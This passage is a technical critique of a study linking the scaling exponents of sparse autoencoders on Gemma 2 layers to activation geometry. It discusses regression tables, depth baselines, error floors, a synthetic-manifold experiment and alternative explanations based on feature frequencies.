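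Multi-scale curvature measures how quickly the cloud departs from a flat approximation. For each point, Zaher and colleagues fit a flat subspace to its 30 nearest neighbours, with as many dimensions as the layer's typical intrinsic dimension, and record the share of variance the subspace misses. They then repeat this with 200 neighbours. A curved surface departs further from flat over a larger neighbourhood, so they use the increase in the missed share as the measure of curvature.

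Tangent variation compares the best-fitting flat directions at a point with those at its five nearest neighbours. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. The last measure, heterogeneity, is the standard deviation of the intrinsic-dimension estimates among nearby points, so it is high where the cloud's local dimension varies.

Factors other than curvature can affect the curvature measure. For example, the estimator might put the dimension of a flat cloud at 20 when the cloud spreads evenly over 60 dimensions, since nearest-neighbour estimates tend to run low when the true dimension is high. Thirty points can span at most 30 directions, so the best 20 directions hold about 90% of their variance. With 200 points, the best 20 directions hold only about 55%. The measure would then be about 0.35, even though the cloud is flat.

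In both models, intrinsic dimension and heterogeneity peak in the middle layers and then decline. Curvature and tangent variation rise through the early layers and stay high.

### Curvature as a predictor

The team regressed w at k = 50 on the logarithms of these measures. The table gives R², the share of the variation between layers that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. For the "held out" columns, the team fit the regression without one layer, predicted that layer, and repeated this for every layer.

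| Predictor | 2B, in-sample | 2B, one layer held out | 9B, in-sample | 9B, one layer held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Curvature | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Layers with more curvature have smaller exponents. Curvature alone predicts the exponent almost as well as all four measures together, and in the 9B model it does better on held-out layers, because the measures overlap so much that the extra ones mostly add noise. The first two layers of the 9B model also lower its scores. In both, the wider autoencoder had a higher error than the narrower one at k = 50, so no sensible exponent exists. Using the plain slope between the two widths and leaving out those layers raised the held-out R² to 0.94 for curvature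 and 0.98 for all four measures.

A regression on the 2B model's curvature also predicts the 9B exponents with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the best possible fit of that form. A regression on the 9B model's curvature predicts the 2B exponents equally well. In the conference abstract, Zaher and colleagues said this indicated "a transferable geometric law". The latest version's abstract omits the phrase, which seems wise because the two models come from one family and their autoencoders from one training pipeline.

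### Depth as the baseline

The exponents of adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model, so averaging the exponents of the two neighbouring layers would predict a held-out layer's exponent very well without any theory. Any quantity that varies smoothly with depth could get a high score in the table above, so geometry has to predict the exponents better than depth does.

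For this test, the team divided each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and held out one block at a time. They also removed the layer on either side of the block to keep close neighbours out of the training data. They compared geometry with polynomials in depth and with a spline, a flexible curve made of cubic pieces. The slopes come from errors on Wikipedia text, and only 41 layers of the 9B model are included because the slope was undefined at the first layer.

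| Predictor | 2B, in-sample | 2B, block held out | 9B, in-sample | 9B, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

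The spline fits better in-sample than every measure of geometry. On held-out blocks, it does worse than predicting the average, while dimension and curvature together still explain most of the variation. The latest version of the paper added this comparison, and its abstract claims only that geometry explains variation "that cannot be reliably captured by layer depth alone".

I find this the most persuasive result in the study, though the baseline is not strong. Polynomials and splines tend to extrapolate badly, whereas the geometry of a held-out layer is measured at that layer. The result shows that layers with similar geometry have similar exponents even when they are far apart in depth. It doesn't show that geometry causes the exponents, because another property of the activations that returns to the same values at different depths could predict them equally well.

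Two further checks are less decisive. Geometry could not predict the variation that a spline in depth left unexplained, and depth could not predict what geometry left unexplained. Only about 1% to 4% of the variation remained in either case. The team also shifted the exponents along the layers relative to the geometry, which keeps both profiles smooth but breaks the match between them. The true alignment fit better than every shifted one, giving p-values of 0.038 and 0.024, the smallest the test can produce with 26 and 41 possible alignments.

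### Floors at six layers

Three layers in each model have enough SAE widths (up to seven) for a fit that includes a floor. In both models, ranking these layers by fitted floor gives the same order as ranking them by curvature or by intrinsic dimension. Two unrelated rankings of three layers would agree in both models by chance about one time in 36, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

Before fitting, the team also removed about 9% of the points, mostly at the two largest widths, because the formula cannot accommodate them. One example is a wider autoencoder with a higher error than a narrower one. The formula did better than three alternatives at five of the six layers on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, but the filtering makes this a weak test of whether the floor is real.

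Zaher and colleagues attribute the floor to curvature. With k active latents, an autoencoder can reproduce only points in a flat region of k dimensions, and a curved surface deviates from its best flat approximation in proportion to the curvature times the squared distance from the point of contact. In the conference abstract, they described this error as an irreducible residual that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold "must leave behind", but they changed "must" to "can" in the latest abstract.

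The weaker wording is right for two reasons. First, an autoencoder can follow the curvature if k is large enough. To second order, a manifold with δ dimensions can bend into at most δ(δ + 1)/2 further directions, so δ + δ(δ + 1)/2 active latents are enough to cover both its own dimensions and those directions. A k of 32 is enough for up to 6 dimensions, which need 27 latents, but not for 7, which need 35. The showcase layers (the six with fitted floors) have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26 and would need at least 135.

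Second, the manifold departs less from flatness over shorter distances, and the distance to the nearest latent shrinks as latents fill the manifold. At infinite width, even one active latent is enough for a perfect reconstruction. The explanation in the paper's appendix, in which the residual survives even when the latents are dense on the manifold, doesn't account for this. A true floor at infinite width would need another cause, such as imperfect training. A curved manifold could still easily produce an apparent floor, because in 20 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes about a million times as many latents.

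### The experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds

Curvature and dimension rise together in Gemma 2, so regressions on real layers cannot separate them well. The latest version of the paper therefore includes an experiment that sets them independently. Each manifold starts as a flat δ-dimensional patch in a 128-dimensional space. A sum of 256 random waves then bends it, and the wave height controls the curvature. The 150 manifolds have between 4 and 16 dimensions, and 13 are exactly flat.

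For each manifold, the team trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. At every width, training ended when the error stopped improving or after 20,000 steps. They measured the slope of the error against width, again without a floor, and the error at the largest width, which they call a floor proxy. The regressions use the 113 curved manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, since 32 active latents can cover the second-order bending of manifolds with fewer dimensions.

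| Measured quantity | R² from intrinsic dimension | R² from curvature | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the error against width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension therefore mostly sets how fast the error falls, and curvature has the larger effect on how much error remains. The error was below 0.00002 on the flat manifolds and between 0.0006 and 0.004 on the least curved of the others. These results support the idea that geometry alone can change the exponent, because each autoencoder had a single manifold that was present on every input, so there were no rare features to miss.

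The results are also what one would expect from covering a manifold with flat pieces, without any floor. The squared error then falls as N^(−4/δ), and it is also proportional to the squared curvature:

error ∝ curvature² × N^(−4/δ)

Curvature multiplies the error by the same factor at every width, so it raises the error at 4,096 latents without changing the slope. Dimension does change the slope, which should fall from 0.57 at 7 dimensions to 0.25 at 16 according to this formula. This prediction can be checked against the measured slopes.

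### Why curvature predicts the exponent in real layers

Curvature explains 9% of the variation in slope on the synthetic manifolds but 93% in Gemma 2 9B. Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the error floor. Suppose two layers both have a reducible error of 0.20 at 16,384 latents and an exponent of 0.39. If the first has a floor of 0.10, quadrupling the width lowers its total error from 0.30 to 0.22, a raw slope of 0.24. If the second has a floor of 0.35, its total error falls from 0.55 to 0.47, a raw slope of 0.12. If curvature raises the floor, it lowers the fitted exponent without changing the underlying one.

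The 2B model fits this description closely. At the three layers with fitted floors, the exponent fitted with a floor stays between 0.38 and 0.40 as curvature increases, while the exponent fitted without one drops from 0.23 to 0.12. This raw slope is the exponent with a floor times the share of the error that is still reducible, so the floor would be about 40% of the error at the flattest of the three layers and 70% at the most curved. In the 9B model, layer 20 has both the highest intrinsic dimension and the lowest exponent with a floor, as the synthetic results would suggest.

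However, the synthetic experiment does not reproduce this mechanism. Its slopes also come from fits without a floor, so if curvature produced floors that flattened the curves, curvature should have predicted those slopes too. Perhaps the effect appears only when the floor is a large share of the error, and the synthetic manifolds didn't reach that range. But then the explanation depends on six fitted floors, three of which show the pattern clearly.

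The regressions may also attribute some of the effect of dimension to curvature, because the two vary together across the layers. The curvature measure can rise with dimension alone, as in the flat 60-dimensional example, which would make their effects even harder to separate.

### Testing the covering formula

The study relates exponents to geometry by regression rather than deriving them. In the regression that also includes intrinsic dimension, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of curvature is associated with a drop in the exponent of 0.094 in the 2B model and 0.046 in the 9B model. No theory predicts these coefficients. The regression is also much worse at predicting how w changes with k, which is the feature of the GPT-4 curve that is hardest for most theories to explain. In the 9B model, the best set of measures reaches an R² of only 0.35 for this change on held-out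 layers.

The closest thing to a derivation is the allocation model that Michaud and colleagues applied to autoencoders, in which a manifold with δ dimensions has a tiling exponent of c/δ, with c = 2 for constant pieces and c = 4 for flat ones. An exponent of 0.15 requires about 13 dimensions if c = 2, or 27 if c = 4. The intrinsic dimensions of 15 to 26 at the showcase layers are between these values, so the formula gives roughly the right size:

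| Intrinsic dimension | Predicted exponent, c = 2 | Predicted exponent, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With c = 4, the predictions cover most of the range of raw slopes at the three 2B layers, from 0.12 to 0.23. These slopes differ by a factor of 1.9, while the dimensions of all six showcase layers differ by at most a factor of 1.7, so the formula could explain most of the spread only if the 2B layers span nearly the whole range of dimensions. If the floor is real, the relevant exponents are 0.38 to 0.40, which require only about 10 dimensions with c = 4 and about 5 with c = 2.

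The formula agrees with the noise calculation in the limiting case of Gaussian noise, which is flat and has as many dimensions as coordinates. Both give an exponent of 2/d at k = 1. Zaher and colleagues make a similar connection. They treat the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues about unstructured components as the effect of high intrinsic dimension, and curvature as an additional effect.

A more basic difficulty is that a layer's dimension can combine the dimensions of several features. If an activation is the sum of points from four independent five-dimensional manifolds, the activations locally have 20 dimensions, but an autoencoder with enough active latents can tile each manifold separately. The exponent would then be c/5, four times the values in the table's middle row. The layer's dimension is at best an upper limit on δ for manifolds that occur together. The training objective also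 matters, as shown by the toy spheres, whose loss fell with a slope of only 0.05 in 6 to 8 dimensions.

### Two widths and unequal training

For most layers, the exponent is the slope of a line through two points. The measurement is stable, since replacing Wikipedia text with web text changed the typical exponent by less than 0.005. But that check reuses the same autoencoders, so it doesn't measure how much the exponent would change if Google retrained them.

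Training length is a larger concern. Google trained the autoencoders with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 latents on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If the tokens needed grow as N^0.65, as they do for GPT-4 autoencoders, the million-latent autoencoders should have had about 60 billion. Of the two widths used at every layer, 16,000 and 131,000 latents, the wider should need 3.9 times as many tokens, but in the 9B model it got only twice as many.

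If undertraining raises the wider autoencoder's error by 5%, the fitted exponent drops by 0.023 in the 9B model and 0.035 in the 2B model. Zaher and colleagues point out that every layer had the same training schedule, so undertraining should not affect the comparison between layers, but this holds only if all layers converge equally fast. If autoencoders learn more slowly at layers with high-dimensional activations, these layers would have lower exponents for a reason unrelated to the limits of sparse approximation. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem by using the same stopping rule at every width, but only for synthetic data.

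### Differences in feature frequencies between layers

Zaher and colleagues did not measure how often latents fire, so they cannot rule out that feature frequencies produce the same pattern. Features differ between layers even though the text is the same. Early layers probably represent mostly individual tokens, and later layers represent topics, grammar and likely next words, so each layer could have its own α. In the discrete-feature theory, w would then vary with α.

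A smaller α also makes the activations higher-dimensional. Suppose a layer's features form six independent lists, each with power-law frequencies, and the most common feature in each list is present on half of the inputs. The average number of features present is then

3 × (sum of i^(−(1 + α)) over all i)

which is about 15 for α = 0.23 and 27 for α = 0.12. If each feature that is present varies in strength, it adds roughly one dimension to the cloud. The exponent would fall from 0.23 to 0.12 while the dimension rose from 15 to 27, close to the values in Gemma 2, although every feature is a straight line. I chose the number of lists to give about 15 features at the first α, so only the ratio between the two counts follows from the theory.

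Feature frequencies could also affect the curvature measure. A point's 30 nearest neighbours contain few rare features that the point lacks, but its 200 nearest contain more. Each of these features adds a new direction, so the best flat fit misses more variance in the larger neighbourhood. A layer with a heavy tail of rare features would therefore appear curved.

There is some direct evidence that frequencies affect how autoencoders use their latents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares autoencoders that fix in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on. Autoencoders with quotas that follow Zipf's law recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than those with equal quotas when their reconstructions were put back into the model. *Position* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial clusters whose frequencies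 fell as rank^(−2). Among the most common clusters, the number of latents per cluster was proportional to frequency^1.26. In the allocation formula, this power is at most 1 when β is positive, so training concentrated latents on common clusters even more than the optimal allocation would. Modest differences in frequency between layers could therefore have large effects on where the latents go.

This alternative can be tested because Gemma Scope is public. One could fit the slope of latent frequency against rank at each of the 68 layers, at equal width and sparsity, and add it to the regression alongside dimension and curvature. Latent frequencies are a distorted measure of feature frequencies, but a distortion that is the same at every layer would not affect the comparison. For the alternative to hold, the slope would have to predict held-out blocks about as well as geometry does. One could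 then check whether geometry still improves the prediction once the slope is included.
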